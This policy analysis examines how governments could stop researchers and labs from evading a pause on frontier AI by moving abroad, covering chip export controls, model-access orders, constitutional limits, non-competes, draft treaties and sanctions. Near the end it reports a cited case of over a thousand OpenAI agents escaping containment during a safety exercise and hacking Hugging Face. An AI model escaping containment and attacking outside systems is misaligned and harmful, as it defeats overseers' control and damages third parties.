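U.S. chip controls could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives, according to Gordon (2022) in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, as reported by Mezha. Chinese firms had expected more controls on equipment, but the limits on people surprised them, according to Sixth Tone's *The Sweeping Impact of New U.S. Semiconductor Restrictions*. One investor called it "inhuman"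 to make people choose between a job and American citizenship.

Western suppliers reacted within days. The American chip-equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from the memory-chip company Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) or prepared to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. An investor told reporters, in an article republished by Sixth Tone, that all of Lam's engineers at Chinese customers had left the country. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers until further notice, according to RSIS's *The US Talents Sanctions* (2022).

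Some Chinese employers also enforced the American rule. YMTC asked Americans in core technical posts to leave, and several had already gone, according to Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022), which cited the Financial Times. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who held an American passport, had stepped down just before the rule came out (Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*). Naura, which makes chip equipment, told its American engineers to stop research and development immediately, according to a single source in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Mezha reported that the engineers kept their other tasks.

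These companies probably went further than the law required. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022) said it was "not accurate" that every American in the industry had to resign, and that people were reacting to how they expected officials to enforce the rule. The bureau's FAQs later explained that Americans needed a licence to approve or deliver shipments to advanced factories, or to service the equipment there. Clerical staff didn't need one, nor did people whose development work wasn't directly connected to supplying or servicing particular items. Thubron concluded in *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* that the rule would affect fewer people than many had feared, though some had already lost their jobs by then.

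The best record of individual choices comes from Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) in Shanghai, because listed companies in China have to announce changes in senior staff. Mezha reported that AMEC's founder and six other top managers and researchers were American citizens in 2022. The table shows what five Americans at the company did.

| Person | What changed | Stayed at AMEC? |
|---|---|---|
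| Gerald Yin, founder and chairman | Gave up American citizenship and became Chinese again | Yes |
| Du Zhiyou | Left the board in early 2023 | Yes, in a senior technical post |
| Huang Qing | Left the board in early 2023 | No |
| Ni Tuqiang | Stopped being a vice-president and "core technical" employee in September 2024 | Yes |
| Yang Wei | Stopped being a "core technical" employee in September 2024 | Yes |

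Zhang reported the two departures from the board in *Tech war*. Xinmei Shen reported the later changes in *China’s top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*, as did Yang and Li in *AMEC senior executives with US citizenship resign, sparking concern*.

All four cited personal reasons for the changes. Only the timing and their nationality link the changes to the rule, and two of the changes came almost two years after it. If the rule was the cause, changing roles may have been enough to comply. AMEC sells equipment to chip factories, so an American there would have needed a licence to approve shipments to an advanced factory, but might not have needed one for other work.

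Yin seems to have escaped the rule by changing his nationality. AMEC's annual reports listed him as American for 2022, gave no nationality for 2023 and listed him as Chinese for 2024, without saying why, according to Yicai Global. In January 2026, when he was 82, the company announced that he would sell some of his shares to pay taxes connected with the change (Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026)).

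Few Americans could easily do what he did. Someone who renounces American citizenship needs another nationality, may face a large tax bill and loses the right to live in the United States. A green-card holder can give up her status more easily, by handing back the card.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many Americans left Chinese chip firms, changed roles or stayed in breach of the rule. The public record shows that many companies complied quickly, but it can't show what share of individuals did, because an engineer who quietly carried on would not appear in a company announcement or talk to a reporter.

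The companies had good reason to comply, because YMTC needed American equipment and a supplier like ASML needed American parts. A foreign AI lab that rented American chips would be in a similar position, and might refuse to hire anyone covered by a ban. A Chinese lab that used Huawei chips and had no American customers would have less reason to refuse.

The 2022 rule was also easier to comply with than a pause would be. An engineer who left YMTC could make advanced chips in Arizona or Taiwan, but a researcher bound by a pause could not legally do the halted work anywhere. A pause would be easier in another way, since most researchers would only have to turn down a foreign job, while the Americans at YMTC had to quit jobs they already had.

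The current version of the chip rule exempts individual Americans who work for a company based in the United States or a close ally, unless the company is mostly Chinese-owned. The rule was meant to stop Americans from helping Chinese employers. A unilateral pause would have to cover allied employers as well, because London and Toronto are among the places researchers would most like to go.

### Controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026

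Export controls on AI have mostly covered hardware, but the US government has twice tried to control the models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a Bureau of Industry and Security rule on remote access to chips took effect and removed the weights control and most of the other provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

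The weights control would have required a licence to send a model's files abroad, but it would not have stopped a researcher from taking her knowledge of how she trained the model to a job where she could train another.

The other attempt, a Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026, did apply to staff. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the problem minor. It said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

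Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on both models, including the controls on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

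For up to 18 days, foreign employees could not lawfully use models their own company had built. But the published accounts of the order describe only limits on access to the models, and nothing that would have stopped employees from explaining training methods or joining a foreign lab. The order has been withdrawn and the weights control is gone, so neither now restricts what AI researchers may share or where they may work.

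The legal basis for the Anthropic order was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the order treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had long held that using software remotely was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented.

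A government planning a pause could learn from Anthropic's response. Foreign staff at frontier labs work on the same systems as their American colleagues, so a know-how control that suddenly barred them from those systems might force a lab to stop much of its work for everyone. The foreign staff would also have a new reason to leave, since they could no longer do their jobs.

### Knowledge and people that the law can't easily reach

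American export rules mostly exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish. An emigrant could therefore give a conference talk in Vienna about a new training method, and any lab in the world could then use it. This exemption matters less for frontier work than it once did, because the leading labs now keep many of their methods secret. Employment contracts and trade-secret law already forbid staff from disclosing them.

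Secrets in people's heads are much harder to protect than files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. He had uploaded files to a personal account, which left a record. A researcher who tells a new colleague that an approach failed at large scale leaves no record, but the advice might save the new lab months of work. Abiri argues that AI researchers change jobs so often that insights don't stay within one institution or country for long.

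Foreign researchers who go home are the largest gap in a rule that covers only US persons. Kim reports in *Coming Home* that Wang Huanyu left Apple's chip team in California in December 2024, after three years there, and joined a Chinese university in Wuhan. The rule would stop binding someone who made that move without US citizenship or a green card, even if he continued the same work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 researchers want to continue halted work abroad, of whom 65 are citizens or green-card holders and 35 are on temporary visas. If a ban on foreign work binds only the 65 and deters three-quarters of them, about 16 would still go, along with all 35 visa holders, for a total of 51. If the government had already given the visa holders green cards, the ban would bind them too, and only 25 of the 100 would go. Some would give up their green cards, so the real effect would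 be smaller. But offering permanent residence could both remove a reason to leave and make a ban on foreign work more effective.

The United States would also struggle to arrest people abroad. Extradition treaties generally require that the act be a crime in both countries. If Britain had not paused, training a large model there would be legal, so Britain would have no reason to send an American back for doing it. She would still risk arrest if she returned to the United States, but that would matter little if she had left for good.

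### What the Constitution allows

Two Supreme Court decisions make a travel ban on a whole profession hard to defend. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the State Department had refused a passport to the painter Rockwell Kent because of his alleged Communist ties. The Court described the right to travel as part of the liberty that the Constitution protects, and ruled that Congress had not authorised the department to refuse passports for this reason. *Aptheker v. Rusk* (1964) concerned an act of Congress that made it a crime for members of Communist organisations to use a passport. The Court struck the law down because it applied to all members, regardless of what they knew or intended or where they wanted to go. A ban on travel by every frontier researcher would have much the same fault.

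The government has more freedom to act against one person. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had campaigned abroad to expose the agency's officers and agents. Officials could make a similar argument for revoking the passport of a researcher who had announced that she would build a banned system in Singapore. The argument would be much weaker against a researcher who knew how to build the system but had announced no plan to do so.

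A know-how control lets people travel, so these cases threaten it less, but it can restrict speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code can be protected speech and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion. The court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. *Bernstein* therefore isn't a binding precedent, but it suggests that courts might object to requiring a licence to publish AI code.

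A more recent Supreme Court decision, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), supports a narrow control. The Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign groups that the government had listed as terrorist organisations, even when the advice concerned peaceful activities. The law forbade only help given to those groups or in coordination with them, so people could still speak and write independently.

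Congress could draft a pause the same way, by forbidding Americans to work for or advise a foreign lab on the kinds of projects the pause halts, while leaving them free to publish and to argue against the pause. This version seems the most likely to survive in court, but judges might defer less to the government when the foreign organisation is a commercial lab in London rather than a terrorist group.

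### Non-competes and garden leave

Employers also restrict departing staff through non-compete clauses and garden leave, in which someone who has resigned stays on the payroll for a few months and may not work for anyone else. People who break these agreements face a lawsuit rather than prison.

California has refused to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 they have been void there under state law regardless of where the employee signed them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't use them to keep most of their researchers from joining a lab abroad. English courts enforce reasonable ones, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used them to keep some staff in Britain from joining rival labs for up to a year, on full pay.

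A pausing state could pay for garden leave, or make labs pay for it. Keeping 1,000 key researchers on the payroll would cost $1 billion a year, assuming $1 million each. Researchers would have less reason to resent paid leave than an unpaid ban like the non-competes that helped drive inventors out of Michigan.

A year away normally makes a researcher less useful to a rival, because the field has moved on. During a pause, her knowledge would go out of date more slowly, because the leading labs would have stopped producing better methods. After a year of garden leave, she might still know more about training frontier models than anyone at the foreign lab that hired her.

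## Action on host countries, hardware and agreements between states

A pausing state could also act against the foreign lab that wants to hire its researchers, or against the country that hosts the lab. It could withhold chips, impose sanctions, close its market or persuade the other government to pause too. No government has tried any of these measures to enforce an AI pause, so the evidence comes from bills, draft treaties and experience in other fields.

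Most proposals begin with hardware, because governments can monitor large computing sites and withhold chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025).

### The hardware ban in the data-centre bill

Section 4 of the data-centre moratorium bill would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without certain laws, starting the day the bill became law. The U.S. Senate text covers chips and products that contain them, including computers and networking equipment. It also covers sales between foreign countries and within a single foreign country. A Malaysian company that owned Nvidia chips could therefore not sell them to an American lab that had moved to the same city. It might still be able to rent them to the lab, because section 4 doesn't cover remote access.

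A country could receive hardware only if it had laws comparable to those that Congress must pass before the American moratorium can end. Its laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the economic gains, and protect electricity customers, the environment and local communities from data centres. The United States doesn't have these laws yet, and few if any other countries would have all of them on the first day.

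This test is poorly suited to preventing leakage. A country that passed all these laws could import American chips and train frontier models while construction in the United States was still frozen. But a country that banned frontier training outright might fail the test because it had no rules on union jobs at data centres. Congress could fix this by requiring a comparable pause instead. The bill also has no procedure for deciding which countries qualify, so the Commerce Department would presumably have to create one.

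The department has sorted countries this way before, in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the rule had three tiers: eighteen countries had unrestricted access to advanced chips, China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban, and the rest faced complicated conditions. A similar rule could put countries that joined a pause in the top tier.

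Chip export controls that cover only some countries tend to move smuggling to others. After the United States restricted exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Section 4 would leave smugglers fewer unrestricted countries to use, at least at first.

The ban would put the most pressure on countries whose AI plans depend on American chips that haven't arrived, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and less on China. It would hurt allies more than the purpose of a pause requires. Because it covers running models at scale as well as training them, a British company couldn't import chips even to serve an existing chatbot. South Korea and Taiwan would lose access to finished American hardware while American companies still depended on them for memory and chip manufacturing, so either could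 retaliate by withholding exports.

The moratorium would also stop data-centre construction and upgrades in the United States, leaving American chip companies with few large customers. They would probably make far fewer AI chips, so labs that moved abroad would find much less spare hardware to rent. That might reduce leakage more than any pressure on foreign parliaments.

Foreign buyers would then have a strong reason to look for chips from companies outside American control. They couldn't switch quickly, because even if Huawei doubled its output every year, it would take between two and three years to reach a quarter of Nvidia's 2026 level. Over a decade, however, a ban that treated allies as harshly as rivals could help foreign chipmakers grow enough to make the ban useless. Exempting allies that joined the pause would reduce that risk and give them a reason to join.

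The Senate bill had no cosponsors by June, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*.

### What the superintelligence bill could reach abroad

The superintelligence bill has tougher penalties than the moratorium bill but a weaker provision on exports. Its "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve and stop doing business permanently, according to MeriTalk. On exports, Sanders and Casar describe only a national policy of pursuing agreements and export controls, which would guide officials but wouldn't by itself stop a shipment. The moratorium bill orders officials to block shipments but sets no prison terms of its own, so prosecutors would probably have to rely on existing export law.

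Neither bill clearly covers an American who does the halted work abroad. Section 4 applies to hardware wherever it goes but doesn't restrict what people do. The superintelligence bill would punish attempts to circumvent the pause, which should cover a founder who sends model weights from San Francisco to Singapore. Sanders and Casar don't say in their summary whether it would also cover a founder who flew to Singapore first and started from scratch.

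Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the law applies abroad. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares the 20-year maximum sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal law in that area, on helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear programme, has the same maximum and expressly applies outside the United States. But the United States would still need Singapore to hand over the founder. A foreign lab with no American staff, chips or customers would have little to fear from either bill.

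### A treaty that bans the research too

A treaty could close this gap by making the host government responsible for stopping the work. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed text so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It sets out 15 articles with a commentary on each.

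The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the superintelligence bill's threshold. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²². Within 120 days, members would have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

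The draft also bans some research, because better methods would gradually make the limits on training useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a training run just under the limit would in two years produce a model that takes nine times as much computing to train today.

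Member countries couldn't fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues had in mind cases where a company in one country employs someone in a second who operates chips in a third. Each government would have to stop the part of the work done in its own country. If Britain and Malaysia had both joined, a team that lived in London and trained its models in Malaysia would be breaking the rules in both countries.

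Officials could track people as well as chips to find a project that had moved. The draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do restricted research, monitor where they work, and place auditors in former AI labs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. If ten people from one halted training team took jobs at the same small software company in Singapore, investigators would have a good reason to visit it.

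Many American researchers would dislike being questioned by Chinese officials, who would also learn whom to recruit. The US government could supervise the interviews, but recruiters could still contact the researchers later.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a computing site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything under 100 to be difficult. A member country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the coalition's demand if there were credible evidence of a hidden site there. But the United States and China would both have to approve the inspection, so either could block a search of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers. Members would offer whistleblowers asylum.

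A country that refused to join would be denied AI chips and the equipment to make them. It could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would watch how it used them. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions and visa bans, then cyberattacks, and finally military strikes on its data centres.

Bombing a data centre could start a war. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed the treaty's rules, but the country under attack would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues reply that force would be a last resort, and that threatening it openly makes it less likely that anyone will have to use it. This argument is more convincing for a small country than for one with nuclear weapons, which is one reason the plan needs China as a founder.

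### A slowdown that keeps research open

*AI 2040*, the slowdown plan from July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Researchers who emigrated would have fewer secrets to take with them, though they would still have their experience. But a lab outside the agreement could read the same published methods, so the plan depends heavily on controlling chips.

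Auditors would track 98.5 per cent of AI chips at declared sites, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents, the other 1.5 per cent would be 750,000, more than the large site in Malaysia is expected to have. These chips would be much less useful if their owners had to scatter them to keep them hidden. The plan also assumes that it will be about ten years before anyone can build up large amounts of compute that inspectors can't track.

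The agreement would make joining attractive by keeping some frontier work legal. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau describes many companies and countries catching up to near the frontier under common rules. A French researcher who left San Francisco could then do permitted frontier work in Paris, and France would have less reason to host a forbidden project. The scenario relies partly on deterrence, including threats to destroy computing hardware, to stop countries that want to race ahead anyway.

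In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that inspections can't keep a government in the agreement after its leaders or relative power change, and that many of the necessary verification systems don't exist yet. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan replies that a country that is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement. But by the same logic, the leading country, which would also have to agree, has less reason to want one.

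### Promises not to recruit

Neither plan appears to include a specific promise not to recruit staff whose work has been halted. The MIRI draft comes closest with its ban on hosting prohibited research. MIRI has also proposed paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make it more expensive for a country outside the agreement to hire them.

A promise not to recruit could be much simpler than a treaty. Britain might agree not to approach staff from halted American projects in return for continued access to chips. Health care has a similar arrangement, a voluntary code adopted by the World Health Organization in 2010 that discourages countries from actively recruiting doctors and nurses from poorer countries with severe shortages. Britain keeps a list of countries where its employers shouldn't recruit, but nurses from Nigeria and Ghana, both on the list, have continued to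 move to Britain in large numbers. They can still apply for jobs there on their own initiative.

AI researchers would find it even easier to apply without a recruiter, since they already know which labs they want to join. A better promise would restrict the work that people from abroad can do. Britain could give an American engineer a visa to build medical software but refuse one for a banned training run. Immigration officials could include this in the checks they already make, although British engineers could still do the training run.

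Governments have also put recruiting valuable scientists ahead of cooperating with each other. Scher and colleagues cite the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. The programme is also a warning, because the United States and the Soviet Union competed for those engineers and put them to work on their own missiles.

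Labs might try to make a no-recruitment agreement themselves. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) urged them to negotiate a common pace that third parties could verify. But American competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing not to hire each other's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other companies give up agreements not to approach each other's employees, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their engineers. Congress would probably have to create an exemption before labs could safely include a no-recruitment promise in an agreement on pace.

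### Sanctions and closed markets

Sanctions can target a single lab without punishing a whole country. The United States could forbid American companies to supply the lab with chips, cloud services or payments. A London start-up that depended on American investors and rented American hardware would struggle to survive this, but a company backed by a powerful government might. Huawei, for example, has been on an American export blacklist since 2019 and now makes China's leading AI chips.

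Retaliation could also make the sanctions too expensive to keep. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its export blacklists to companies' subsidiaries, and China announced tighter controls on rare earths, which many electronics makers need. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Allies can also resist. European Union law forbids its companies to obey certain American sanctions. A pausing state would have a better chance of succeeding if it consulted the host government first, limited the sanctions to the lab and promised to lift them as soon as the work stopped.

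Closing the market to models trained in breach of a pause becomes more effective as more countries do it. By the earlier break-even formula, a lab that lost 40 per cent of its revenue would need to increase its sales elsewhere by 67 per cent. If a larger coalition closed markets that supplied 75 per cent of its revenue, the lab would need to quadruple its remaining sales.

The host country might complain that a ban on such models broke international trade rules, which limit discrimination between foreign suppliers. In 2001, the World Trade Organization accepted a United States ban on shrimp imports from fleets that didn't protect sea turtles, after the United States had changed how it applied the ban. A pausing state could argue that it, too, was objecting to a dangerous method of production. It would have a stronger case if it banned only models trained above the threshold, wherever they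 came from. MIRI's broader proposal would ban AI services from countries outside the agreement, which could also punish companies that had nothing to do with frontier training.

### The last country outside

Each country that joins a pause leaves fewer places for labs to relocate, so each remaining host could gain more. In an invented example, ten countries could host the halted work, which would bring in a total of $20 billion a year, shared equally among the countries outside the pause. Each country inside the pause withholds $1 billion a year in trade from each country outside.

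| Countries in the pause | Gain to each country outside | Trade it loses | Better off outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| 3 | $2.9 billion | $3 billion | No |
| 5 | $4 billion | $5 billion | No |
| 7 | $6.7 billion | $7 billion | No |
| 8 | $10 billion | $8 billion | Yes |
| 9 | $20 billion | $9 billion | Yes |

Once three countries have joined a pause, others do better by joining too, until eight have joined. The last two would rather stay out and host the researchers and firms that leave the other eight.

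Withholding chips could persuade the last two countries to join. If a hardware shortage kept any one country from earning more than $5 billion from exiled labs, those two would also lose by staying outside. So chip controls can both slow down a single exiled lab and limit how much of the world's halted work one country can take in.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade in a similar way. Members stopped trading those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But industry was developing substitutes, so countries gained little by staying out. A country that hoped to lead the world in AI would expect to gain much more by staying out of a pause. MIRI adds that AI companies there would lobby against joining, because they would keep the profits of success while everyone shared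 the damage from a disaster.

The table also doesn't explain why the first three countries would join at a loss. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares these founders to the Western powers and the Soviet Union, which fought together because they feared Hitler more than each other. The comparison holds only if governments come to fear AI more than they fear each other. Accidents might persuade them. Axios reported that when Sanders announced the superintelligence bill, he cited a case in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

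### Which countries would have to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach today's frontier in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Help from emigrants could shorten both times.

The table shows how the main routes would close as more countries joined. Each row includes the countries in the rows above it.

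| Countries added | What their joining would close | Main routes still open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The largest centre of frontier work | Britain, Canada, China and many others |
| Britain, Canada, Switzerland and the EU | Most of the foreign destinations that researchers preferred in 2019 | China, Singapore and the Gulf |
| China | The easiest move for many Chinese-trained researchers, and the main chip supply outside American control | Large sites in Malaysia and the Gulf |
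| Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | Most of the remaining supply of new chips and chipmaking equipment | Chips already installed in other countries |
| Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | The largest known sites in the remaining countries | Small or hidden clusters, and research that needs few chips |

Britain and Canada would matter most in the first months of an American pause, and the rest of Europe would matter more later. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies, including European ones, could pool their computing power and train frontier models within a few years, though they would probably need to invest much more to keep up. If the United States and China paused without them, these economies would have the opportunity to do this and experienced people to hire.

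Taiwan is essential to an agreement because of its chip factories, but China would object if Taiwan signed as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could instead declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does under the nuclear non-proliferation regime.

The threat of losing future chip deliveries might persuade Malaysia and the Gulf states to keep out labs that move abroad to avoid a pause, even if those countries never signed an agreement.

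Any of these countries could also withdraw later. The MIRI draft would require a country to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before leaving. Nobody could easily force the United States or China to do that. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions, and it had far less economic power than either country. A major member that left with its chips intact could start hiring researchers from the countries that were still pausing.
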